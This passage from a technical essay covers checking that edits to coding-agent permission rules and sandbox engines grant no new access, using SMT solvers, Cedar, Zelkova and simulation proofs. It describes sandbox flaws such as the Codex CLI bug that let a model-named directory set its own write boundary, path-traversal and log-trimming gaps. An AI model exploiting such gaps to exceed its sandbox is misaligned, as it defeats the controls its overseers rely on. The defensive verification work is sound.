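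A method that compares only decisions could miss this bug, because the damage happens while sudo is still reaching its decision. One could run both versions on thousands of combinations of users, commands and rules, and find that their decisions differ only where 1.9.14 is more accurate. To catch the bug, a test would have to record which files sudo opens before it reaches a decision, and fail if any of them is in a place the user can write to. A proof would have to show that nothing the user controls can determine which code the engine runs. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof covers that property.

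### Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532)

Codex CLI is the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox is meant to confine writes to the folder where the user started the session. *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 the sandbox could instead allow writes to a folder the model named. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission to. The separate block on network access still worked.

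Bolin (2025), in *docs*, presents version 0.2.0 as the first official release of Codex written in Rust, replacing one written in TypeScript. The database entry therefore dates the fault to the first release of the rewrite, but does not identify the edit that caused it.

Judging from the code, the bug probably entered through a change to the Rust version of Codex. OpenAI's *feat*, the record of that change, describes an effort to let other programs use Codex as a server. A server may have to handle a session in a different folder from the one where it was started, so the developer passed the directory along as a value named `cwd`, for "current working directory", instead of having the code look up the process's own current directory.

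But there were two such directories. The user chooses the session's directory, while the model may choose the directory for a single command through an argument of the tool call. According to a comment in the new code, sandbox policies use the session's directory, but the functions that set up the sandbox received the command's. If a user starts Codex in `/work` and the model asks to run a command in `/home/ann`, the policy still reads "the agent may write in the current directory", but that now means Ann's home folder.

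The developer tested the change by starting Codex with `/tmp` as its directory and asking it to list the files, which it did correctly. The session and the command had the same directory in this test, as they usually do.

The fault was in official releases for eleven weeks, from Bolin's release note of 1 July 2025 to the repair on 18 September. More people became exposed to it during that time. Willison notes in *codex upgrade* that version 0.20.0, in August, dropped the TypeScript code completely, so even people who installed Codex through the package manager npm received the Rust program.

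The repair (Bolin, 2025, *fix*) gives the functions two separate directories and adds a test that distinguishes between them. Running the code from before and after the earlier change on the same requests would also have revealed the problem, if some requests named a folder outside the session's folder. An analysis that traces values through the program could go further and show that nothing in the model's reply reaches the setting for the sandbox's boundary.

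Claude Code's deny rules needed repairs for a similar gap in path handling, according to OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), which followed four months later.

### Patterns

These cases are known because somebody found and published them, so they can't be used to estimate how often refactoring widens access. An estimate would also have to count the refactorings that left access unchanged and the faults nobody has found yet. The cases are more useful for showing reviewers what to look for, and someone refactoring the rule about `/work` could just as easily make most of the same mistakes.

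Refactoring sometimes separates a check from the action it protects, as in `waitid()`. Suppose the function that writes the agent's files checks each path itself. This is slow when the agent writes a hundred files to one folder, so a developer makes the callers responsible for the check. Every existing caller does it correctly, but a year later someone adds a new caller and forgets the check. Torvalds' solution of putting the check in a step that no caller can leave out applies here too.

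Dirty Pipe involved an inverted default. Marking folders as "writable" is safer than marking them as "protected", because a folder with a forgotten mark then stays closed instead of open. Hellwig's flag was of the safer kind, since the kernel appended data only where the flag was on. It failed because older code didn't switch the flag either on or off. A developer who changes the meaning of a missing mark has to check every place that creates a record, including places that the edit doesn't touch.

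A merge can also remove guards, especially those that exist in only one of the two versions. A company that keeps its own copy of an open-source agent, with stricter rules added, faces Damien Miller's problem every time it merges an update. Reviewers may have carefully checked both the update and the company's rules, but neither review covers the combination. The company therefore has to run its comparison on the merged code.

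In both sudo and Codex, the restricted party could set part of its own restrictions. The developers passed along a directory name that looked like harmless information about where to work, which unintentionally let a user choose sudo's libraries and a model choose its own sandbox. It is worth checking who can set any value that affects a boundary, and checking again after each edit.

A comparison is most likely to miss an old fault that a change makes reachable. Both the original `/work` rule and the corrected one allow a write to `/work/../etc/passwd`. This does no harm if the program that calls the rule first simplifies every path, because the rule then receives `/etc/passwd` and refuses the write. Suppose a developer then removes the simplification, thinking that the rule already handles such paths. The rule hasn't changed, so a tool that compares its two versions will correctly report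 that they are equivalent, even though the agent can now overwrite `/etc/passwd`. Only a comparison that includes the calling program will find the fault.

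## Proving that a policy edit grants nothing new

An edit is easier to check when it changes only the rules, because the engine still applies rules the same way. Rules are also often simple enough to translate into logic. A program can then search for a witness, which is a request that the new rules allow and the old rules deny. The search covers every possible request, including the infinitely many that nobody would think to test.

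### The method, applied to the /work rule

We first write each version of the policy as a formula that is true for exactly the requests that version allows. The variables are the fields of a request. Both versions of our rule concern the same agent and the same action, writing a file, so the only variable we need is the path, p.

```
Old(p) =  p starts with "/work/"  and not (p starts with "/work/.git/")
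New(p) =  p starts with "/work"   and not (p starts with "/work/.git/")
```

To find a witness, we look for a p that makes this formula true:

```
New(p) and not Old(p)
```

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The theories are built-in methods for reasoning about kinds of data, such as numbers and text.

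Old(p) is false if p doesn't start with `/work/` or if it starts with `/work/.git/`. New(p) excludes the second case, which leaves the paths that start with `/work` but not with `/work/`. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the solver returns an example such as `/workshop/a`.

The solver could also give `/work`. A developer might dismiss that witness because `/work` is a directory and the operating system won't let a program write to it as if it were a file, so it is worth adding the condition that p is not `/work` and running the solver again.

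Suppose the developer now tries to fix the rule by changing its first line to `root = "/work/"`. The exception for git is still `root + "/.git/"`, which now evaluates to `/work//.git/`, with two slashes. The solver returns a new witness, `/work/.git/config`, because the exception no longer matches the paths it should protect.

A better repair leaves `root` as `/work` and tests whether the path starts with `root + "/"`. For this version to allow a path that the old one refuses, the path would have to meet all of these conditions:

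- It starts with `/work/`.
- It does not start with `/work/.git/`.
- It either does not start with `/work/` or does start with `/work/.git/`.

Each option in the last condition contradicts an earlier condition, so the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. This proves that no path of any length is a witness. The solver gives the same result with the two versions swapped, so the repaired rule is equivalent to the original. Here a person could see this by comparing the two formulas, but the same procedure works when a developer has reorganized dozens of rules.

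### Margrave

In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) describe Margrave, an early tool they built for such comparisons. They imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the policy, which removes the information from the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Margrave compares the old and new policies and lists the differences.

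Margrave uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. A decision diagram resembles a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the user a student?", that ends in a decision. Margrave's diagrams have four possible endings: permit, deny, "not applicable", and one for combinations the user has declared impossible. To compare two policies, Margrave merges their diagrams into one with sixteen possible endings, one for each pair of old and new decisions. The routes that end in "not applicable before, permit now" describe new access.

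In one example, a university's policy lets faculty assign grades and students receive them. A careless edit gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight combinations of role, action and grade type that the new policy permits for the first time. Four involve external grades, which only faculty should be responsible for, so an administrator who reads the list has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

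Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. The policy needed 50 yes-or-no variables. Loading it took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. The thesis *Margrave* describes a later version of the tool that can list every consequence of a policy change.

The original Margrave handled only part of XACML, a standard policy language, and treated each value in a policy as a separate symbol. This works well for a short list of roles but badly for file paths, because the tool can't infer that a path starting with `/work/` also starts with `/work` unless somebody adds that as a constraint.

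### Zelkova

Policies for Amazon's cloud are full of text patterns and ranges of network addresses. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies for SMT solvers. An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under further conditions. The policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. If A₁, A₂ and so on stand for the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on for the deny statements, the formula is:

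(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The reverse is false, because the second policy also lets strangers read the exam, the answers and the class roster, despite its deny statement, which applies only to students.

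The translation into logic has to be exact. In the pattern `ab*bc`, the star stands for any text, including none. A translation that checks only whether a string starts with `ab` and ends with `bc` would wrongly accept `abc`, which has one `b` when the pattern requires at least two. Zelkova therefore excludes `abc` explicitly.

Fields missing from a request need similar care. One of the paper's policies lets anyone send messages to a queue if the message's source is a particular topic. A variant adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to this condition, which makes it also true when the request has no source field. The variant therefore lets anyone send messages to the queue, even though the prefix sounds stricter. Zelkova correctly marks the first policy as closed to the world and the variant as open.

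Zelkova's comparison has the same four outcomes as Cedar's. It returns "unknown" if it encounters a construct it can't handle or the solvers time out. The 2018 version did not show users a witness, though Backes and colleagues planned to add one.

### CheckNoNewAccess

AWS offers customers a check for whether a policy edit widens access. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, it takes the existing policy, the new policy and the policy type, which can be an identity policy for a user or role (an identity that people and programs can take on) or a resource policy for something like a storage bucket. The result is PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if it "might allow new access". The response can also include reasons, which identify statements in the policy by name or position. It has no field for an example of a newly allowed request, so the developer has to work out which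 requests the statement newly allows.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a policy that lets users start and stop only virtual machines labelled with their own names. When an edit removes the label condition, the check returns FAIL. Developers can run the check while editing a policy on AWS's website, which AWS says highlights the statement that grants new access. They can also run it automatically on each proposed change and have the result posted as a comment for reviewers.

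The "existing policy" can be a reference policy written by a security team, rather than the previous version. The reference policy sets the maximum access anyone may have, usually by allowing actions broadly in one statement and denying the dangerous cases in another. Any policy that passes the check allows none of those cases. In AWS's example, the reference policy denies passing certain powerful roles to other services, because a developer could use this to gain extra privileges.

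A reference policy also prevents the baseline from drifting as the team accepts edits that widen permissions, because it stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it. A team that runs coding agents could use a reference policy that allows everything except writes to git's hooks.

### Cedar

The designers of Cedar made policies easier to compare by restricting the policy language. A condition can test equality, match simple text patterns and check group membership, but it can't contain loops. Cedar also checks policies against a schema, which lists the kinds of user and resource, their attributes and the possible actions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) show in *Cedar* that these restrictions make comparison decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

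Groups were the hardest part, because they can contain other groups. The condition "team A belongs to team B, and team B belongs to team A" can never be true in Cedar, which forbids circular membership, but a solver without that rule will produce two teams that contain each other and report a false witness. Stating the rule for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy can access only a finite number of users, groups and resources, so their translation states the rule only for those.

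The method was tested on the kind of refactoring that developers do for readability. Two rules let the same people write to a code repository and triage its issues, and the new version merges them into one rule that covers any action "in" a list of those two actions. The versions are equivalent under the original schema. If a new action is added to the schema as a subtype of writing, the merged rule covers it but the original rules do not. A proof of equivalence therefore holds only for a particular schema, and a developer who changes the schema has to run the comparison again. In three sample applications, the solver typically checked such an edit in less than a tenth of a second.

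AWS released its Cedar comparison tool as open source in June 2025. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the policy service for AWS's agent gateway builds the Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The comparison reports a separate result for each tool, so a reviewer can see, for example, that an edit left the refund rule unchanged but loosened the discount rule.

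### SymCert: proving the analyzer correct

A mistake in translating the policy into a formula could make the solver prove the wrong thing, and its output would not reveal the error. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this problem for Cedar with an analyzer proved correct in Lean. The proof guarantees that if the analyzer reports no witness, none exists (soundness), and that any witness it reports is real (completeness).

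SymCert's components translate each rule into a formula, combine the permits and forbids, rule out circular groups, and turn the solver's solution into a concrete request. The last step is hard because the solution describes infinitely many possible users and resources, and the ones that don't affect the decision may break Cedar's rules. In one example, the solver finds a course that a policy lets users take, but its solution also contains a category that belongs to itself. SymCert removes the circularity without changing the policy's decision and returns an ordinary course that a developer can inspect.

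The proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the program itself, and they exposed subtle errors in how the translation simplified formulas and handled failing rules. Once these were done, Torlak wrote and proved five new analyses in one working day, including one that checks whether one policy allows everything another allows.

The guarantees assume that the SMT solver is correct. They cover the Lean program, but AWS's production service runs a Rust version of it. AWS compares the two every day on random inputs, which is good evidence that they agree but not a proof.

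### Edits that need no solver

In the formula for AWS policies, adding a deny statement adds a way for a request to fail, and deleting an allow statement removes a way for it to succeed, so neither edit can let through a request that the policy previously refused. In any policy language where deny overrides allow, a short script can therefore approve an edit that only adds denies or deletes allows, even if the conditions inside those rules are too complicated for a solver.

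The script has to work with whole rules, because adding words to a rule can widen it. AWS gives the example of an agent that may apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. A developer adds a condition to the exception, so it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The rule now looks stricter, but the agent can discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it could not do before. If the script treats an edited rule as a deletion and an addition, it will count the edit as a new allow rule and send it to a solver.

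A script that checks only a policy's rules can also miss changes to the data those rules depend on. AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) shows a deny statement that blocks every request to a storage bucket unless it comes from one private network. Adding a computer to that network exempts its requests from the deny statement, even though the policy hasn't changed.

The same thing can happen within one edit. Suppose our agent may write anywhere in `/work`, but a deny rule blocks writes to any folder that is not on a list named `editable`. A developer adds a deny rule for `/work/secrets/` and, in the same edit, adds `infra` to the list. The only rule change is a new deny, so the script approves the edit. But because the older rule blocks folders that are not on the list, a longer list blocks fewer requests, and the agent can now write to `/work/infra/`.

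A solver can miss this too. Cedar's comparison considers every possible state of the data, but it always applies the old and new rules to the same data, so it would correctly report that the new rules are no wider. To catch the problem, the developer must include the old list in the old formula and the new list in the new one. The solver can then return `/work/infra/deploy.sh` as a witness.

Another exception arises because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose a forbid rule protects `/work/.git/`, and a developer extends it to cover any file that is marked secret or is in that folder. This should only narrow what the agent may do. But if a file has no "secret" attribute, looking it up produces an error, Cedar skips the whole rule, and git's hooks lose their protection. Cedar's validator catches this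 mistake by requiring the rule to check first that an optional attribute exists, so the quick test is safe only for policies that have passed validation.

### When the solver has no answer

Questions about text patterns can be very hard. Backes and colleagues tested two leading solvers on whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because everything that matches the first pattern also matches the second, but neither solver could determine this. AWS built a third solver for such cases, and Zelkova runs all three at once and uses the first answer. In a sample of a million questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds.

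An automated check may return "unknown" when it can't prove whether an edit grants anything new. If the check lets such edits through, someone could hide a widening of permissions in a rule too complicated to analyze. An edit with no proof should therefore fail, or at least go to a person.

An approximate check is less dangerous if its only errors are false alarms. Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms but should not miss new access. Cedar's analysis avoids both kinds of error. But decidability doesn't guarantee speed, so even a Cedar check needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if it times out.

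### Several policies at once

Whether AWS allows a request may depend on the user's policy, the resource's policy and others that apply to a whole organization. Suppose a user's policy has a single statement, which denies deleting backups, while the backup store, in the same account, has a policy that lets this user delete them. The deny statement overrides the store's policy, so the user can't delete the backups. If somebody removes that statement, the user can. Comparing the two versions of the user's policy finds no newly allowed request, because neither version allows anything by itself.

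Analyzing each policy separately and combining the results can miss access that AWS allows, as Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*. In their example, a role named Ace in one company's account tries to read photos in another company's bucket. The bucket's policy gives access to the first company's account but doesn't mention Ace, so Zelkova finds that this policy alone doesn't allow Ace's request. AWS does allow it if Ace's own policy permits reading the photos, because the account can pass its access on to its roles.

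Barnett and colleagues built a tool that represents these relationships directly. For the bucket's policy, it checks whether Ace has access and whether Ace's account does. Amazon uses the tool internally to test changes to organization-wide policies before they take effect. The tool answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds.

Cedar compares whole sets of policies, so the comparison covers their combined effect if each set is complete. Coding agents can have the same problem as AWS when allow rules are in a project's settings and deny rules are in the user's. Anyone comparing two versions should first collect all the rules that apply to a session.

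### Whether the model matches the engine

A solver analyzes a model of the engine, and the real engine may behave differently. Barnett and colleagues tested their model on about 1,500 cases, covering the ways different types of policy can combine to allow or deny a request. The model agreed with AWS's engine every time. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and it missed two edge cases, which led AWS to improve the documentation. An outsider who had built an analyzer from the original documentation could have made the same mistakes. Barnett and colleagues did not retest how the engine reads a single policy, because they relied on Zelkova for that.

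For Cedar, the model is a formal definition of the language in Lean, and AWS tests the engine against it with random inputs. This testing had uncovered 26 bugs by the time of Torlak's talk *Cedar* (2024).

Someone who wants to compare rules for a coding agent may have to write the model from scratch, including how the engine treats wrappers, compound commands and links. In our small example, if the model simplifies every path first but the engine does not, the solver will miss an edit that newly allows `/work/../etc/passwd`.

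## Permissions that depend on earlier actions

A solver can compare two policies one request at a time only if the engine always gives the same answer to the same request. But under many useful rules, the answer depends on what the agent has already done. A quota may let an agent send five emails and stop the sixth, or a person may approve a single deletion. To apply such rules, the engine has to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions, which is called the engine's state.

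*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in the first, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

Our `/work` rule might need something similar. Suppose a web server publishes everything in `/work/site/`, while `/work/secrets/` holds the project's passwords. The agent needs both folders, but a page it writes after seeing the passwords might contain them. A developer therefore adds a flag, which is off at the start of each session:

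```
when the agent reads a path that starts with "/work/secrets/":
    secret_read = true

refuse a write if  path starts with "/work/site/"
              and  secret_read is true
```

Later, another developer notices that the engine also logs every request, so the flag seems redundant. The new version removes the flag and searches the log for a read from `/work/secrets/` instead. To save memory, the log holds only the latest 100 requests.

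At the start of a session, both versions allow and deny the same requests, so comparing their answers to single requests reveals no difference. But under the new version, the agent can read a password, make 100 harmless requests and then put the password on the website, because by then the log no longer contains the read.

### Comparing sequences

The comparison therefore has to cover sequences of requests. Let L(P) be the set of sequences, starting at the beginning of a session, in which version P allows every request. The new version P′ is no wider than the old version P when L(P′) ⊆ L(P). A witness is now a sequence that only the new version allows. For the trimmed log, the shortest witness has 102 requests.

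An engine that allows a sequence of requests must also allow every shorter sequence that begins it. So in the shortest witness, both versions allow every request except the last, which only the new version allows. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language for agents in which a policy is a pattern for whole sequences of tool calls. The engine permits a call only if the history plus that call could begin a sequence that fits the pattern.

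The sequences must also include any results that affect the state. Suppose the old version counts every attempt to send an email against the quota, and the new one refunds attempts that fail. The agent can now try again after a time-out, even though the mail server may have delivered the first copy. Comparing the versions will expose this difference only if the sequence records that the first attempt failed.

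Inclusion protects any rule of the form "this never happens". Schneider shows that ruling out more sequences never breaks such a rule, and that a monitor that only watches a program and stops it can enforce no other kind of rule.

A change that allows fewer sequences of actions can still break a rule about what outsiders can infer. Suppose an agent that can't open a patient's record may post "yes" or "no" on a public page. A new version lets it post "yes" only if the patient has a certain disease. The agent can now reveal the diagnosis by trying to post "yes", because the post appears only if the patient has the disease.

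### One check per step

Nobody can list all the sequences, because a session can go on indefinitely. A simulation makes that unnecessary. It is a relation that pairs states of the new version with states of the old one and meets two conditions:

1. It pairs the two starting states.
2. If it pairs two states and the new version allows a request in its state, the old version also allows that request, and the relation pairs the two resulting states.

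Suppose the states of the old and new versions can be paired so that their starting states form a pair and, from any pair, the old version allows every request the new version allows, with that request leading to another pair. Then the old version allows every sequence of requests that the new version allows.

Suppose the developer's new version had kept the whole log, while the old version kept only a flag. We can pair a log with a flag if the flag is on only when the log contains a read from `/work/secrets/`. This condition holds at the start because the flag is off. Reading a secret turns the flag on and adds the read to the log, and other requests only lengthen the log, so the condition still holds after any number of requests. If the new version allows a write to `/work/site/`, the log contains no such read, so the flag is off and the old version allows the write too.

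With the trimmed log, the proof fails at the third check, because adding a request to a full log can remove the only record of a secret being read while the flag stays on. Testing every sequence of up to 101 requests would not have revealed this problem.

A failed proof may only mean that somebody chose a poor relation. If both versions have finitely many states, a program can search for the answer instead. It starts with the pair of starting states, follows every request that the new version allows, and records each new pair. If the old version refuses one of these requests, the path to that request is a witness. If the program runs out of new pairs first, the pairs it has recorded form a simulation. For the trimmed log, the program only needs to store how many requests ago the agent last read a secret. That gives 101 states, and the flag has two, so there are at most 202 pairs.

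This search is exact if each request leads to only one next state. Otherwise, inclusion can hold even though no simulation exists, as *Abstraction Refinement for Trace Inclusion of Infinite State Systems* (2014) points out. The same request can seem to lead to several states when the model omits a person's answer or a tool's result. Recording those answers and results in the sequence removes the ambiguity.

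Sometimes an edit changes only the rules that read the state, not the code that updates it. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) compares two policies for software that manages conference papers. One lets reviewers read a paper's scores once they have submitted a review. The other also requires that they have no conflict of interest. The difference matters if the chair discovers a conflict after the review is in, because the first policy still lets that reviewer read the scores.

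Their algorithm examines each state that the software can reach under the supposedly narrower policy. If it finds a difference, it returns the request and the events leading to it. Considering only reachable states avoids some false alarms. Suppose an edit replaces "is assigned to the paper" with "has reviewed the paper". The new rule is no wider if the software accepts reviews only from assigned reviewers. Cedar's comparison also covers states the software can't reach, so it would flag the edit because of a reviewer who had reviewed a paper without being assigned to it.

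### Permissions that run out

The rules in Agenra, the policy language with a core proved in Lean, include grants that an agent can use up. The engine searches the grants in order and deducts the request from the first one that covers it and has quota left. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first grant covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. A developer then extends the first grant to cover either object.

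| Sequence | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete B | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | Refused at B |
| Delete A, then A again | Refused at the second A | Allowed |

After the edit, deleting A uses up the first grant. The remaining grant doesn't cover B but still allows another deletion of A, so the edit blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one. Comparing single requests at the start of a session would not show the difference, nor would a test that deleted B and then A.

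Agenra's checker looks for a simulation in which the new version can match every step of the old one. The resulting certificate proves that L(P) ⊆ L(P′), meaning that the edit breaks no task the old version allowed. No-widening requires the reverse, L(P′) ⊆ L(P), and a new policy that allowed everything would still satisfy the certified property. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and treat safety as a separate obligation. In one of their examples, the checker certifies an edit that raises the number of times an agent may send a report from one to two.

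One way to check safety is to search all workflows up to a chosen length for forbidden effects, but the search time grows quickly with length. In the report example, a search of up to six events took less than a second, while a search of up to eight visited over 12 million points and took more than two and a half minutes. Checking a certificate typically takes about a tenth of a second and covers workflows of every length.

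A team could use the same method to check that an edit doesn't widen permissions by asking for a certificate for the reverse edit, from the new version back to the old, which would prove L(P′) ⊆ L(P). Agenra can always certify raising a quota or adding a grant at the end of the list, so the reverse edits, lowering a quota or deleting the last grant in the list, never widen what the agent may do.

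Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 edits they had written, including all 24 orderings of four grants. A separate program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 edits preserved every sequence that had been allowed before. The checker certified all 21 and none of the other 30. Two of the certified edits extended a grant to more resources and violated the separate safety specification.

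They also made 67 small systematic changes to policies and ran the workflow search on them. Five changes allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked a useful task, and two did both. Replaying the forbidden calls on the tools confirmed the faults. Another 31 did not affect the verdicts, and Agenra rejected the remaining seven as malformed.

The researchers wrote these edits themselves, so the counts are weak evidence of how often real edits go wrong. They tested one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised a free quota from five messages to ten. With two chats to choose from, the old quota allows 63 message sequences and the new one allows 2,047, including the original 63. A check against widening would report the 1,984 added sequences as witnesses, though all were intended. The result covers only successful messages in one quota period, because Dyad refunds failed messages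 and renews the quota, while the model does neither.

The proofs assume that the Python layer can be trusted, that tools return the same results under both policies, and that the engine handles one call at a time. If the engine handled two at once, it might allow both to use the last unit of quota. Agenra uses a lock to prevent this. A developer who removed such a lock to make an agent faster could widen the agent's authority without changing any rules.

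The proofs also assume that the agent is starting a fresh task, but a developer may install an update while an agent is working. If the new version resets its counters, an agent that has already used its one permitted deletion can make another. Little research deals with permissions that last this long. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority, and that almost none offered a way to revoke a permission during use or let it expire.

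### When a stricter grant allows more

Suppose the first grant covers both A and B from the start, and a cautious developer removes A from it. The agent can now do A and then B, which it could not do before. In an AWS policy, by contrast, making an allow statement cover less can only narrow access.

This can do harm if, for example, A is reading customer records and B is posting to a public website. Before the edit, the agent could post and then read, but not read and then post. The stricter grant lets it read and then post, which is the dangerous order. The old version would always have allowed the same actions in some order, so the edit matters only if their order matters.

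In *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, Barth and Mitchell (2006) found this problem in licenses for digital music. They proved that it affects every engine that decides on each action as it occurs and can't later change which right it used, not only engines that search grants in order. Any such engine refuses some actions under a more flexible license that it allows under a less flexible one.

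Suppose one grant covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used only once. When the agent asks for A, the engine must use one of them before any later requests arrive. If it uses the first, it must later refuse B. But if the first grant were narrowed to cover only B, the engine would use the second for A and could then allow B. The same problem arises with C if the engine uses the second grant for A.

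Shivakumar and colleagues reran one of Barth and Mitchell's examples. A license allows one play of song a, b or c, and one play of song d under a dated right. The player uses the dated right first whenever it applies. Extending that right to cover a raises the number of allowed sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15, but the listener can no longer play a and then d, because playing a uses up the dated right. Undoing the change would forbid five sequences and allow one that the extended license forbids.

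Barth and Mitchell offer two remedies. One is to accept only licenses from a class for which an engine can decide on each action as it arrives without this problem. The other is to let the engine revise its earlier choices, so that when B arrives after A, it counts A against the other grant instead. With either remedy, a stricter license never allows more than a looser one. Revising earlier choices would also fix the broken task in Agenra's example, but the agent could still delete A twice unless the policy separately limited deletions of A.

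### When the rules can create and transfer rights

These comparisons assume that the agent can't change the rules or create new parties that the rules cover. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems where it can. Their model has a standard access table, with a row for each user or program, and a set of commands that change it. The commands check whether certain rights are in the table and, if so, add or remove rights, rows and columns. For example, a command may let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it.

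Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether some series of commands could leak a given right, meaning put it in a cell of the permissions table that didn't have it before. The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape is a row in the table, and rights record the symbols on the tape, the machine's state and the order of the squares. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every machine.

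The question becomes decidable if commands can't create anything, because the table then has only finitely many possible contents. It is still PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, since no command can then create a row and give it rights in the same step. Harrison and colleagues considered this case unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this case is.

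Their theorem rules out a single method for all systems, but people can still prove particular systems safe. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model in the same year, and an algorithm can answer the safety question for it in time proportional to the system's size. The model has a few fixed rules for passing rights on.

The theorem doesn't apply to comparing two versions of the `/work` rule, because both sets of rules are fixed and each has finitely many states. The search through pairs of states must therefore end, although it may take too long to be useful. Forty independent flags give more than a trillion states.

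The problem may return if an agent can start subagents and pass permissions to them, because each subagent adds a row to the table. It may also return if the rules change during a session. Sapien policies, for instance, can contain placeholders that the system replaces with newly generated rules while the agent works. Capping the number of subagents makes the number of states finite again if the rules are otherwise fixed, but Harrison and colleagues warn that such a cap doesn't make the question easy to answer.

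## Proving that a rewritten enforcement engine decides as before

Comparing two policies assumes that the same engine reads both. But developers also rewrite the engine without changing the policy, as OpenAI did when it replaced the TypeScript version of Codex with one in Rust. Engines are harder to compare than policies because they contain loops, depend on other programs and may never finish running.

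Suppose the engine for our `/work` rule consists of two functions. `simplify` resolves dots and repeated slashes in a path, and `decide` applies the rule to the result. A developer rewrites both to make them faster, and we want to know whether the new engine allows anything the old one refused.

### What the two programs must have in common

Strichman's *Regression Verification* defines six notions of program equivalence, but two ordinary ones and a weaker, one-sided relation are enough here.

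| Relation | Requirement | Does it rule out widening? |
|---|---|---|
| Full equivalence | Both versions finish on the same requests and give the same decisions | Yes |
| Refinement | The old version allowed every request that the new one allows | Yes |
| Partial equivalence | Whenever both versions finish, they give the same decision | Not by itself |

Refinement is exactly the condition that a change never widens what the agent may do. Full equivalence is stricter, so an engine that closes a security hole fails it. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) argue in *Differential Assertion Checking* that most software changes, including some that developers call refactoring, alter behavior in some way, and that equivalence is too strong a requirement for them.

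Many tools prove partial equivalence. *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) defines this as two programs giving equal outputs on equal inputs whenever both finish. Suppose the old `simplify` ran forever on paths with a certain combination of dots, so the agent never got permission to write to them. If the new version finishes and allows the write, the two engines are still partially equivalent, but the agent has gained a permission.

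The new version might also hang on a request that the old one refused. This is harmless if the runtime treats a time-out as a refusal, but some software lets the call continue, as Claude Code does when a hook times out. A team that has proved partial equivalence therefore still needs to show that the old engine always finishes and that a hang in the new one blocks the request.

### Comparing functions in pairs

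Ordinary program verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, argue that writing one is often as difficult as writing the code, and propose using the previous version as the specification instead. The general problem is still undecidable, but Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, argue that it is often easier in practice because the two programs divide naturally into matching parts, and in most practical cases assuming that matching loops behave alike is enough to prove that they do.

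For our engine, a checker would proceed as follows:

1. Match each function in the old program with one in the new program.
2. Start with `simplify`, which calls no other function. Translate both versions into formulas and ask an SMT solver for a path on which their results differ.
3. If there is none, replace both versions with a single symbol, S. The solver knows nothing about S except that it gives equal outputs for equal inputs.
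4. Compare the two versions of `decide` when each receives S(p).

Microsoft Research's summary of Strichman's talk describes this technique of replacing functions already proved equal with uninterpreted functions. It saves a great deal of work, because the solver doesn't have to analyze the handling of dots and slashes again when it compares the rest of the engine. The effort depends mainly on how much the versions differ rather than how long they are.

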